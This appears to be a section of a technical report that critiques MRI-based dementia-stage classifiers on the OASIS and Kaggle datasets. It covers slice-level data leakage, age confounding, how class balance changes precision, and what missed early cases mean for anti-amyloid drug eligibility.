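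Four scans of one brain on one day add very little information about moderate dementia. Only two people in OASIS-1 have moderate dementia (a CDR score of 2), a man and a woman, one in their seventies and the other in their eighties. If the Kaggle set also comes from OASIS-1, its 64 moderate slices show the same two brains.

Researchers normally need separate people for training, validation and testing. Two people cannot fill three sets, and every way of placing them leaves a gap:

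| Placement of the two people | Result for moderate dementia |
|---|---|
| Both in training | No test case, so recall is undefined |
| One in training, one in testing | The network learns the stage from one brain, validation has no case, and the test has one patient |
| One in validation, one in testing | The network never trains on the stage and has no reason to predict it |
| Both in testing | The network never trains on the stage |

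Cross-validation helps a little because it can test each of the two people with moderate dementia on a network trained on the other. But even if both were classified correctly, the exact 95% confidence interval for recall would run from 16% to 100%, so no split of these data can give a useful estimate of recall for moderate dementia in new patients. Studies that report four-stage results on these images usually split them by slice. When they do, their recall for moderate dementia measures how well a network classifies other slices from the same two people it trained on.

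### How familiar slices reach the test set

If a researcher randomly assigns 70% of the Kaggle slices to training, each person's 32 slices are split across the sets. For any test slice, about 22 of the person's other 31 slices are in training, and the chance that none are is practically zero. Training and test images are even more alike in the OASIS set, because each slice has two or three counterparts at the same position in repeat scans of the same person. For a person with four scans, there is a 97% chance that at least one of a slice's three counterparts is in a 70% training set.

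Deenadayalan and colleagues looked for this overlap in their own split of the Kaggle set. They shrank every slice to 32 by 32 pixels and compared each of the 960 test slices with all 4,480 training slices, using cosine similarity. For two images with pixel values $a_i$ and $b_i$, this is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The similarity between two images equals 1 when they are the same apart from overall brightness. Of the 960 test slices, 874 (91.0%) had a similarity of at least 0.99 to their closest training slice, 938 (97.7%) had at least 0.98, and all had at least 0.95. None reached 0.999.

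A similarity of 0.99 does not prove that two slices show the same person. All the slices show a head-shaped object on a black background, and shrinking them removes much of the detail that distinguishes one brain from another. Deenadayalan and colleagues do not report how similar slices from different people are, so there is no baseline for the 91%. The figure may reflect neighbouring slices of the same brain. If each person's 32 slices are consecutive and 70% of slices go into training, about 90% of test slices would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. That is close to 91%, though the match could be chance.

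The researchers had already searched for identical files and found none. This is weak reassurance, because such a search does not detect different slices of the same brain.

Deenadayalan and colleagues argue that the overlap inflates the scores but still allows fair comparisons between designs, since every design had the same split. This is only partly right, because a design that is better at memorising brains gains more from the overlap. The ranking may therefore reward memorisation as well as the ability to recognise disease.

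### What controlled comparisons found

Researchers have known about the problem for years. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues reviewed 32 studies that applied convolutional networks to MRI. They found clear data leakage in six and possible leakage in ten more, whose descriptions were too thin to tell. They list four causes:

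- splitting by slice, or by visit when the same person has several scans
- making altered or synthetic images before the split, as in ADD-Net
- starting from a network that someone had already trained on the test people for a related task
- choosing training settings on the test set

Only one of the reviewed studies that classified single slices had neither suspected data leakage nor a misleading use of accuracy. Its accuracy was 81% for distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people and 57% for three classes.

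Wen and colleagues then produced the leakage on purpose. They trained a network on slices from ADNI to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, once with each kind of split, and afterwards tested both versions on 200 ADNI participants whom they had set aside at the start. Balanced accuracy was:

| Split between training and validation | Validation score | 200 new people from ADNI | AIBL | OASIS, aged 62 or over |
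|---|---|---|---|---|
| By person | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| By slice | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The network trained with the slice-level split had a perfect validation score in all five folds but was wrong about a quarter of the time on new people. It did about as well on them as the network trained with the patient-level split, so leakage had made the validation score useless without much changing the network's accuracy.

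In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues measured the gap on several collections. They took eight slices per person, adapted three networks that had already learned from everyday photographs, and tested each network with both kinds of split. The task was again to separate patients from healthy people, with equal numbers of each, so guessing gives 50%. The ranges cover the three networks:

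| Data | People | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS-1 | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| ADNI | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| OASIS-1, small samples | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| OASIS-1, random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

When each patient's label is random, a network can score well above 50% only by identifying the patient from the scan and repeating the label it learned for that patient.

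Splitting by slice inflated accuracy most in small samples. Cutting the data from 200 people to 34 lowered accuracy on new people by about 12 points but raised accuracy under the slice-level split to 99%. A stage with only two people is a far more extreme case of a small sample.

Leakage may also change how networks rank. On ADNI, the network that did best on new people had one of the two lower scores under the slice-level split. The differences were only one or two points, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about comparing networks on a slice-level split.

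Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted, reaching nearly 100% accuracy on the training images in many runs. Better training might have raised the results on new people and narrowed the gap, but it is unlikely to have closed all of the roughly 30 points.

This experiment used 200 OASIS-1 participants, made up of 100 healthy people and all 100 of the dataset's people with dementia. According to the counts in *XDementNET*, the Kaggle set has the same make-up. If it comes from OASIS-1, its patients are the same people, although its healthy participants may differ. With all dementia stages grouped together, Deenadayalan and colleagues' main run separated healthy slices from dementia slices with 96.5% accuracy. The best estimate of a network's accuracy on new people from the same source is 66–69%.

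Studies still split scans by image. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2026 systematic review, found that about 31% of the studies it covered fed their networks slices or patches, and that few of those using convolutional networks reported splitting by person. *PCA-Enhanced Deep Features for Alzheimer’s Disease Stage Classification with EFMM*, also from 2026, reports 97.19% accuracy on what its abstract calls an "independent test set", but it claims only image-level accuracy.

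### The same slices, split both ways

Those experiments had two classes of equal size. Sifat and colleagues repeated the comparison on the four-stage OASIS set, where the classes are very unequal. With a slice-level split, their network reached 99.19% accuracy. When they split the data by person instead, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, accuracy on the 53 test subjects was 79.25% and macro F1 was 0.435.

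The paper does not give the recall for each stage or how many of the 53 people were at each stage. It reports only that non-demented people were easier to identify than people with very mild or mild dementia. But the class mix can be inferred by taking 15% of the people at each stage and rounding down, which gives 42 non-demented, 8 very mild, 3 mild and no moderate, exactly 53 in total. A test set without moderate cases would also explain why the paper does not discuss them here.

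If this is the right mix, labelling everyone non-demented would be correct for 42 of 53 people, or 79.25%, which is exactly the accuracy Sifat and colleagues report. Even if the mix was slightly different, the baseline would be close to this, because non-demented people make up 77.9% of the whole set. When accuracy dropped from 99.19% to 79.25%, the network in effect lost nearly all its advantage over a rule that ignores the scan.

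Labelling everyone non-demented would also give 42 correct answers, and so the same overall accuracy as the network, but a macro F1 of only 0.29 over three stages. The network must therefore have staged some patients correctly. To end up with the same total, it must also have given a dementia label to one healthy person for each patient it staged correctly.

Sifat and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most affect a network's answer. In their examples, the slice network relied largely on the image's borders and background under both kinds of split. One or two heat maps are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the network having learned features other than disease.

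Their main experiment used whole three-dimensional scans, merged the dementia stages, and tested each of the 235 participants with a CDR score once through five-fold cross-validation. The network classified 170 participants (72.34%) correctly, with accuracy between 63.8% and 76.6% across folds and an AUC of 0.778. They report that it missed people with dementia more often than it misclassified healthy people.

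The slice network has the higher accuracy, at 79% against the 3D network's 72%, but it probably did not beat its majority-class baseline. The 3D network beat its own baseline of 57% by 15 points. One task has two classes and the other has four, so the comparison is little evidence of whether 3D input is better. It does show that a researcher can lower accuracy by choosing a less misleading test.

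### Young adults in the healthy class

Even a subject-level split can flatter a network if the healthy people are much younger than the patients. OASIS gives the ages in OASIS-1:

| Age | Non-demented | Very mild | Mild | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 218 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60s | 25 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 70s | 35 | 32 | 15 | 1 |
| 80s | 30 | 22 | 9 | 1 |
| 90 or over | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

More than two thirds of the people without dementia are under 60, and 138 of them are under 30.

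Age alone is a strong predictor of dementia in this collection. A program that used only a person's row in the table, and ranked older people as more likely to have dementia, would have an AUC of 0.85 on all of OASIS-1. Among people aged 60 or over, its AUC would be 0.52, barely better than guessing. A network that can estimate age from a scan could therefore look like a good dementia detector on the full collection.

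The young adults raise accuracy because they are easy to classify and because they make the healthy class larger. Among people aged 60 or over, 35% have very mild dementia, so a network that missed all of them would lose 35 points of accuracy in this age group, but only 17 points across the whole of OASIS-1. A network that correctly separated healthy people from patients for 119 of the 198 older participants (60%) and recognised every younger adult as healthy would be 81% accurate on all 416 people.

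Per-stage recall doesn't reveal the problem. If a network gave a dementia label to half of the 98 healthy older people and to none of the younger ones, its recall for the non-demented stage would still be 84%. A memory clinic sees mostly older people, so about half of its healthy patients would receive a false alarm.

This affects the OASIS set especially. OASIS-1 has only 98 healthy people aged 60 or over, so at least 187 of the set's 285 non-demented people must be younger. These younger people make up at least half of the set. The Kaggle set has only 100 non-demented people, and their ages are unknown, so the effect there could be large or absent.

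Sifat and colleagues' 3D experiment left out most of the young adults, but 37 of its 135 healthy participants were under 60. Age alone would give an AUC of about 0.65 on their 235 people. The network reached 0.778, so it learned something beyond age. If it labelled all 37 younger people correctly, it labelled 133 of the 198 older ones correctly, or 67%.

That agrees well with other results. Wen and colleagues excluded everyone in OASIS-1 younger than 62, the age of the youngest person with dementia. Their networks, trained on ADNI, had balanced accuracies of 0.61 to 0.73 on the rest. Yagis and colleagues used healthy people aged 59 to 94 and found 66–69%. These studies suggest an accuracy of around two thirds for telling older people with mostly very mild dementia from healthy people of similar age using one MRI scan.

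### Staging only people aged 60 or over

*TriFuse-AD*, a draft paper and benchmark in a public repository, is one of the few studies that have tried to separate the stages under these stricter conditions. It uses only the 198 OASIS-1 participants aged 60 or over, and merges mild and moderate dementia into one class of 30 people, alongside 98 people without dementia and 70 with very mild dementia. It splits the data by person and repeats five-fold cross-validation with three random seeds, so each model has 15 runs. It also excludes the CDR and the scores of a short memory test from the inputs, because these nearly determine the stage.

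The network they proposed combines slices in three planes with demographic information. Its macro F1 was compared with several simpler models:

| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| *TriFuse-AD* network | 0.488 |
| Simple network (DenseNet) with the extra data added at the end | 0.497 |
| Model that receives no images | 0.480 |
| Decision trees on a table of measurements (XGBoost) | 0.474 |
| Labelling everyone non-demented | 0.22 |

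The last row follows from the class sizes. All the trained models did much better than that, but their scores were close to one another. The proposed network's score had a standard deviation of 0.066 across runs, several times its lead of 0.014 over the decision trees. The developers report that no network working from MRI alone beat the decision trees. They conclude that most of the usable signal lies in demographic facts and measurements of the brain's size and shape, and that the networks extracted little more from the images.

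This study is a draft, and its summary gives no recall for individual stages, so it is unclear how many of the 70 very mild cases any model found. Each test fold also had only about six people in the merged class. Still, the developers published their code and data, and the result is consistent with the studies of two-class problems. Deenadayalan and colleagues reported a macro F1 of 0.968 for their main run on Kaggle slices, twice as high as in this study. Differences in the classes explain some of that gap, but the slice-level split probably explains most of it.

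### Why intervals for the moderate class are too narrow

Even exact confidence intervals assume independent cases. Slices from one person are not independent, because a network that classifies one slice correctly will probably classify the next one correctly too.

Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if the results for a person's slices are unrelated and 1 if the network always gets all of them right or all of them wrong. If a test has $n$ slices, with $m$ slices from each person, they are worth roughly

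$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. Take a test set with 15% of the OASIS set's moderate slices. That is 73 slices from two people, or about 36 or 37 each. Suppose the network labels all 73 correctly:

| Intraclass correlation | Equivalent number of independent cases | Lower limit of the 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 16 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 39% |
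| 1 | 2 | 16% |

The published results do not include the correlation, but it is probably high, since the slices are about a millimetre apart and many are repeat images of the same position. Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the apparent precision. Taking more slices from the same two scans would not help much, because with a correlation of 0.5 the equivalent number of cases cannot exceed four.

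Bootstrap intervals have the same weakness when they come from resampling slices, as Deenadayalan and colleagues' did. Resampling people instead would keep each person's slices together, but two people allow only three possible samples (the first person twice, the second person twice, or one of each), so the interval would hardly be worth reporting.

All of these calculations assume that the network was not trained on scans of the two people with moderate dementia. After a slice-level split, its training data included other slices from both, so even the interval from 16% to 100% is too optimistic. It would apply only to new slices from the same two brains, and the test would include no new patients with moderate dementia.

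## Testing on equal numbers of each stage

A random sample of 600 slices from the OASIS set would include only about three that show moderate dementia. Zuniga and colleagues instead drew 150 slices from each stage for their test set. They compared ten networks on these 600 slices, and the best, VGG16, labelled 572 correctly, an accuracy of 95.33%. A network that missed a whole stage could reach at most 75% on this test set. The precision and F1 from this test set apply only to a population in which one person in four has moderate dementia.

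### Ten networks and the boundary they shared

Zuniga and colleagues trained all ten networks, which were pretrained on ImageNet, for 25 more passes with the same settings. They used 800 training slices for each of the first three stages. OASIS has only 488 moderate slices, so they put 100 in training, 200 in validation and 150 in testing. They repeated each moderate training slice about eight times per pass, with small random rotations and brightness changes.

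| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | Errors in 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 134.3 | 95.3% | 28 |
| ResNet18 | 11.3 | 94.0% | 36 |
| ResNet34 | 21.4 | 94.0% | 36 |
| ResNet50 | 24.0 | 93.3% | 40 |
| ResNeXt50 | 23.5 | 92.5% | 45 |
| ResNet101 | 43.0 | 92.2% | 47 |
| DenseNet121 | 7.2 | 91.7% | 50 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.3 | 90.3% | 58 |
| DenseNet169 | 12.9 | 90.0% | 60 |
| MobileNetV3-L | 4.2 | 88.2% | 71 |

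The order of the top three networks is uncertain. VGG16's exact 95% interval, about 93.3% to 96.9%, includes the scores of the next two, and each network was trained only once.

All ten networks most often confused non-demented slices with very mild ones. These confusions made up 51% to 79% of each network's errors, although they are only two of the twelve possible kinds of wrong label. The more accurate networks mostly avoided other errors. VGG16 made 22 errors between these two stages and 6 others, compared with 36 and 35 for MobileNetV3-L.

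VGG16's precision and recall for each stage, together with those 22 errors, allow only two confusion matrices, and no cell differs by more than one slice between them. One of the two is:

| True stage | Predicted non-demented | Predicted very mild | Predicted mild | Predicted moderate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 132 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0.880 | 0.936 | 0.907 |
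| Very mild | 8 | 142 | 0 | 0 | 0.947 | 0.904 | 0.925 |
| Mild | 1 | 1 | 148 | 0 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.980 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The networks of Deenadayalan and colleagues and of Adeyemi mostly erred towards the healthy label, whereas VGG16 erred towards dementia. It labelled 18 of the 150 non-demented slices (12%) as demented and 9 of the 450 dementia slices (2%) as non-demented. Zuniga and colleagues consider this beneficial, because an unnecessary referral does less harm than a delayed diagnosis. Whether a clinic would agree depends partly on how many healthy people it tests, which an equal-class test set does not reflect.

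### What equal classes fix

When a test set has equal numbers of all four stages, accuracy equals balanced accuracy. Weighted and macro averages are also equal, as Zuniga and colleagues note when they report only the macro versions.

When a test set has equal numbers of each stage, high overall accuracy limits how many examples of any one stage a model can miss. VGG16 made 28 errors on a test set with 150 examples of each stage, so even if all 28 had fallen on one stage, recall for that stage would still have been 122/150, or 81%. With the natural OASIS proportions, the same accuracy would allow much lower recall on the two rarest stages.

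Testing on equal numbers of each stage also makes the recall estimate for the rarest stage more precise. If a network's true recall for moderate dementia is 90%, an estimate from 150 independent test cases is typically off by about 2.4 percentage points, and one from three cases by about 17. A random test set would need about 26,600 slices to include 150 moderate ones. For this benchmark the gain in precision is smaller than in that example, since all the moderate slices come from two people and Zuniga and colleagues split the data by slice.

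### Why precision changes with the mix

The number of cases from other stages in the test set affects a stage's precision, because any of them could be misclassified as that stage, but it does not affect the stage's recall.

Let $s_j$ be the share of stage $j$ in a population, and let $r_{jk}$ be the fraction of cases truly at stage $j$ that the network labels $k$. Then $r_{kk}$ is the recall of stage $k$, and

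$$P_k = \frac{s_k\, r_{kk}}{\sum_j s_j\, r_{jk}}$$

The numerator is the share of the population that correctly receives label $k$, and the denominator is the share that receives it at all. For one stage against the rest, with share $s$, recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $f$ (the fraction of all other cases that wrongly receive the label), the formulas for precision and F1 become:

$$P = \frac{sR}{sR + (1-s)f} \qquad\qquad F1 = \frac{2sR}{s(1+R) + (1-s)f}$$

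A network that finds 99% of moderate slices and mislabels 1% of the others as moderate would find 483 of the 488 moderate slices in the whole OASIS set. It would also label 859 of the other 85,949 slices moderate, so its precision would be 483/1,342, or 36%, and its F1 would be 0.53. On a test set with equal classes, the same network would have a precision of 97% and an F1 of 0.98. To reach 90% precision when moderate slices make up their natural share of 0.56%, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about 0.06%, or one in 1,600 of the other slices.

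VGG16 labelled none of the 450 images from other stages as moderate dementia, so its calculated precision for that stage is 100% at any mix of stages. But zero in 450 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.8%, which would make its precision on the OASIS set about 41%. A test set with equal classes measures the recall of a rare stage well, but it has too few images of the common stages to measure precision for the rare one.

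A contest in another branch of medicine shows the effect on real images. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report on 11 teams' programs for finding early cancerous changes in photographs of the oesophagus. They measured precision at the threshold where each program found 90% of the abnormal images. The winner's precision was 0.320 on the full test set, where about one image in eight was abnormal, and 0.035 when they resampled the abnormal images to a ratio of 1 to 100. From the first figure, the formula predicts 0.033 for the second. The winner's AUC of 0.920 on the full test set does not show that 96 of every 100 alarms could be false at the lower ratio.

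The formula also held in finance. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, used one detector to find when economic announcements occurred from share-index prices. They searched three lists of candidate dates, of which 100%, 82% and 10% were real announcements, and precision was 100%, 91% and 18% respectively. Someone who had tested the detector only on the first two lists would have expected about 95% precision on the third.

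Other common scores also change with the class balance of the test set. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and scored them first on balanced test sets, then on sets where the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest. When the networks were not adjusted, accuracy changed by as much as 0.18, F1 by 0.46 and the Matthews correlation coefficient by 0.32. The OASIS set is more imbalanced, with its largest class 138 times the size of its smallest.

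### The benchmark reweighted

A researcher can convert results from one mix of stages to another without running the network again, by multiplying each row of the confusion matrix by the stage's share of the target population divided by its share of the test set, then recalculating every measure. Converting VGG16's results to the OASIS mix means multiplying the non-demented row by 3.11, the very mild row by 0.64, the mild row by 0.23 and the moderate row by 0.02.

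Two mixes of stages closer to practice than the OASIS set's are also worth testing. The first comes from a memory clinic in Barcelona. García-Gutiérrez, Alegret and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the sound of the cognitive status*, describe 1,500 people examined there, of whom 135 had a CDR of 0, 826 had 0.5, 398 had 1 and 141 had 2. The second comes from a national survey of older people in the United States. Synnott, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing financial risk from out‐of‐pocket expenditures across dementia stages*, use it to estimate that about 11% of people aged 65 or over have dementia, of whom 57% are at the mild stage, 24% moderate and 19% severe. Their figures imply that another 6% have mild impairment without dementia.

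The survey staged people by cognitive test scores rather than the CDR, so treating its mild impairment group as very mild dementia is a rough approximation. The table's last column leaves out severe dementia, which VGG16 has no label for.

| | Test set | OASIS set | Memory clinic | US, 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share non-demented | 25% | 77.8% | 9.0% | 85% |
| Share very mild | 25% | 15.9% | 55.1% | 6% |
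| Share mild | 25% | 5.8% | 26.5% | 6% |
| Share moderate | 25% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 3% |
| Majority-class baseline | 25.0% | 77.8% | 55.1% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 95.3% | 89.7% | 95.6% | 89% |
| Precision, non-demented | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.99 or more |
| Precision, very mild | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Precision, mild | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| F1, very mild | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Macro F1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

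Recall and balanced accuracy are the same in every column. The other possible confusion matrix would change the precisions by less than five points.

With the OASIS mix of stages, VGG16's accuracy falls from 95.3% to 89.7%, because its recall is lowest for non-demented slices, which now make up 78% of cases. Its lead over always predicting the most common stage shrinks from 70 percentage points to 12. In every 1,000 slices, about 150 would be correctly labeled very mild, and 73 non-demented slices would be mislabeled as very mild.

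In the memory clinic, accuracy is almost the same as on the balanced test set, and nearly every dementia label is right, but 28% of the non-demented labels would go to people who have at least very mild dementia. A doctor there should distrust the non-demented label, rather than the very mild label as in general-population screening.

The mix of stages in the general population is uncertain, because it depends on age and on how researchers define the earliest stage. In a Japanese community sample aged 75 or over, *Patients With Very Mild Dementia May Confuse Objective Cognitive Impairments* reports 66 people at CDR 0, 86 at 0.5 and 26 at 1 or above. With that mix, if the last group is counted as mild, VGG16's precision for very mild dementia would be 93% instead of 42%. Fewer than half of the people the researchers approached took part, so the sample may not represent the town.

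Research cohorts have yet another mix of stages. In the ADNI sample in *Biomarkers and phenotypic expression in Alzheimer’s disease*, 37% of people were cognitively normal, 43% had mild cognitive impairment, 19% had mild dementia and nobody had moderate dementia. Precision depends on the mix of stages, so precision measured on a research cohort may not hold in a clinic, even if the network's errors at each stage stay the same.

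### The case for balanced test sets

The best argument for testing on equal numbers of each stage is that it makes comparisons between networks fair. If two teams test on different mixes of stages, the better network can have the lower F1. *Mind your prevalence!* recommends balanced metrics for this reason. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), US guidance on medical devices, also lets companies add diseased cases to studies of software that marks suspicious areas for radiologists, which makes the studies smaller and cheaper. It warns, however, that the changed disease rate will probably alter how the radiologists perform.

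But researchers do not need a balanced test set, because the reweighting formula also works in the other direction. They can test on every available image and then calculate precision as if the classes were equal in size. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) does this for precision-based measures with any chosen class ratio, and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) recommends it for macro precision, which otherwise depends on the class mix even though it weights every class equally. Zuniga and colleagues left tens of thousands of non-demented slices out of their benchmark. Testing on more of them would have measured the false-alarm rates far more precisely without changing the comparison between networks.

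Papers should report both balanced figures for comparing networks and precision and F1 at a stated, realistic mix of stages for judging usefulness. Researchers in other fields already do this. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* recalculates precision and F1 for infection rates from 5% to 15% and plots the results as curves.

Accuracy reweighted to the realistic OASIS mix of stages is more uncertain than accuracy on the balanced test set. More than three quarters of the reweighted figure depends on recall for the non-demented stage, which Zuniga and colleagues measured on only 150 slices. The exact confidence interval for that recall is about 82% to 93%, and this range alone could put the reweighted accuracy anywhere between 85% and 94%.

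Godau and colleagues adjust the network as well as the score. A network trained on equal numbers of each stage treats every stage as equally likely, so they recalibrate its probabilities to the expected mix. This lowered the error rate by an average of 25% in relative terms across their 30 tasks. With the OASIS mix of stages, the adjusted network would label more borderline slices healthy, which would raise accuracy but lower recall for very mild dementia.

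Reweighting also assumes that the network's error rates within each stage are the same wherever it is used. That is doubtful here because the healthy class in the OASIS set includes many young adults. VGG16 would probably have a higher false-alarm rate among a clinic's older patients than the 12% in the benchmark. Reweighting cannot remove the effect of the slice-level split either, which Zuniga and colleagues list as a limitation, so accuracy on new patients would almost certainly be below 89.7%.

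## What a missed very mild or mild case costs

Reweighting a confusion matrix estimates how many people in a clinic would get a wrong label, but it treats all wrong labels as equally serious. A healthy person labelled very mild will probably have more tests, while a person with very mild dementia labelled non-demented may go home without them. ADD-Net+ labelled 62 very mild slices non-demented and 27 non-demented slices very mild. The harm from those 62 misses depends on what the patients would otherwise have had: an earlier diagnosis, time to plan and, for some, a drug that slows the disease a little.

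### How often doctors already miss early dementia

Dementia diagnosis is already slow. *Time to Diagnosis in Dementia* (Kusoro, Roche and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies and found an average of 3.5 years between first symptoms and diagnosis. *Undiagnosed dementia and mortality among older adults* used national surveys that tested people aged 65 or over and questioned their relatives. Among those found to have dementia, 45.1% in the United States and 76.1% in Brazil had no diagnosis. In Singapore, the undiagnosed share fell from 70.6% to 51.5% in ten years, according to *Prevalence of dementia in Singapore*, which also cites a review of 23 studies with a pooled figure of 61.7%.

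Doctors recognise the earliest stage, mild cognitive impairment, far less often. *Expected and diagnosed rates of mild cognitive impairment and dementia* compared diagnoses in Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, with the number of cases a statistical model predicted. Between 2017 and 2019, doctors had diagnosed 7.9% of the predicted cases of mild cognitive impairment. That figure depends on the model's accuracy, but studies that examined patients directly also found low rates. Primary care doctors identified 6% of cases in a small American study and 11 to 12% in a German one.

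A network that finds 87% of dementia slices can't be fairly compared with these numbers, even though its rate looks much better, because many of the people in the surveys had never come to a doctor's attention. Lack of memory complaints was one of the things linked to going undiagnosed. A network is only used on people who have had a brain scan, and a doctor often orders that scan because somebody is already worried. So some of the people it misses were close to a diagnosis, which a false all-clear could prevent.

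### What the patient loses

A doctor who trusts a false non-demented result may put off the work-up, including memory tests, and ask the patient to come back if symptoms get worse. By then the patient may be at the next stage.

A missed case also delays planning. Most people with very mild or mild dementia can still decide who should manage their money and what care they would want. To give someone power of attorney, a person must understand what it means, and that understanding becomes doubtful at the moderate stage, when memory loss is severe. Meanwhile, relatives go without advice, and nobody checks whether the patient is still safe to drive or is taking medicines correctly.

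These losses are hard to quantify. In the US and Brazilian surveys, people with undiagnosed dementia were more likely to die within four years than people without dementia, but dementia itself shortens life, so this doesn't show that the missed diagnosis caused harm. A diagnosis doesn't guarantee help either. In Singapore, only about 34% of people with diagnosed dementia were taking medication for it.

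### Which stages can start an anti-amyloid drug

Lecanemab (sold as Leqembi) and donanemab (sold as Kisunla) are antibodies that clear amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. For these drugs the stage decides who may start. In FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for lecanemab, revised in July 2026, the US regulator tells doctors to begin treatment at the stage of mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, after confirming that the patient has amyloid. The lecanemab trials enrolled people with an overall CDR score of 0.5 or 1. The treatable stages are therefore roughly the two that this report calls very mild and mild:

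| True stage | Can the patient start either drug? | Wrong label that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Non-demented (CDR 0) | No | Very mild or mild: needless tests, possibly needless treatment |
| Very mild (CDR 0.5) | Yes, with confirmed amyloid | Non-demented: treatment delayed or never offered |
| Mild (CDR 1) | Yes, with confirmed amyloid | Non-demented or moderate: treatment delayed or refused |
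| Moderate (CDR 2) | No | Mild: risk of side effects without trial evidence of benefit |

Confusing very mild with mild hardly affects this decision, since both stages qualify, but it still counts as a full error in the accuracy score.

The gene variant ApoE4 also matters, because people with two copies have more side effects. The US label warns about them but lets them have lecanemab. European regulators exclude them from both drugs. In late 2026 the position was:

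| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Approved in 2023 | Approved in 2024 |
| European Union | Authorised in April 2025 for people with no more than one copy of ApoE4; treatment stops at moderate disease | Authorised in September 2025 for people with no more than one copy of ApoE4; 18 months at most |
| United Kingdom | Licensed in August 2024; no routine NHS funding | Licensed in October 2024; no routine NHS funding |

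The EU details come from the European Medicines Agency's pages *Leqembi* and *Kisunla*, and the UK licence dates come from Alzheimer Europe's *NICE publishes final guidance recommending against routine NHS use* (2025).

Access to the approved drugs varies by country. According to Eli Lilly, which makes donanemab, Medicare covers them if the patient has a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, confirmed amyloid and a doctor who takes part in a patient registry. Spain's health ministry refused in October 2026 to fund either drug (Redacción Médica, *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los fármacos para el alzhéimer*, 2026). Denmark's medicines council turned down donanemab on 25 November, citing doubt about its effect and the possibility of serious side effects (B.T., *Medicinrådet anbefaler ikke Eli Lilly-medicin mod Alzheimers*, 2026). German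 doctors had been using both drugs for just over a year by then, according to APOTHEKE ADHOC's *Alzheimer*.

In England, NICE decides whether treatments are worth their cost to the NHS, and it rejected both drugs for the third time in June 2025. The manufacturers appealed, and a committee met on 8 July 2026 to reconsider how it had valued the effects on carers and the cost of the infusions. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (2026) reports that by the end of that month Eisai, which makes lecanemab, was negotiating a price and Lilly had not yet accepted the committee's assumptions. Neither drug had routine funding on 9 November, when BriefTea's *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends Dementia Drug Block* summarised a call by the former prime minister and 48 others for a dedicated drugs fund.

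A missed case can deprive an American patient of the chance of treatment, though at least for now it does not do so for an NHS patient in Manchester.

### How much the drugs would have helped

The main lecanemab trial measured decline on the CDR-SB, the 0 to 18 total of the six CDR ratings, where higher is worse. The main donanemab trial used the iADRS, a 0 to 144 scale of thinking and daily function, where lower is worse. The donanemab figures come from *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*, a 2026 review:

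| Drug and group | Change on drug | Change on placebo | Less decline | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab, all participants | +1.21 | +1.66 | 27% | 4.9 months |
| Lecanemab, no more than one copy of ApoE4 | +1.22 | +1.76 | 31% | 5.5 months |
| Donanemab, low or medium tau | −6.02 | −9.27 | 35% | 6.1 months |
| Donanemab, all participants | −10.19 | −13.11 | 22% | 3.9 months |

The last column is the percentage multiplied by the trial's length, about 18 months, which assumes that patients on placebo decline at a steady rate. The results are consistent with NICE's statement, quoted by Pharmaceutical Technology, that the drugs delay progression from mild to moderate disease by four to six months.

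Whether patients gain more by starting earlier is less clear than the percentages suggest. FDA gives a single lecanemab result for the two stages together, and 62% of the participants had mild cognitive impairment. The donanemab trial grouped people by tau, a second protein, which spreads through the brain as the disease advances. Decline slowed by 35% in people with less tau and by 22% in all participants, but the difference from placebo in points was about the same. It was 3.25 points for people with less tau and 2.92 for all participants, and on the CDR-SB it was 0.67 and 0.70. The percentage is higher for people with less tau mostly because they were declining more slowly anyway.

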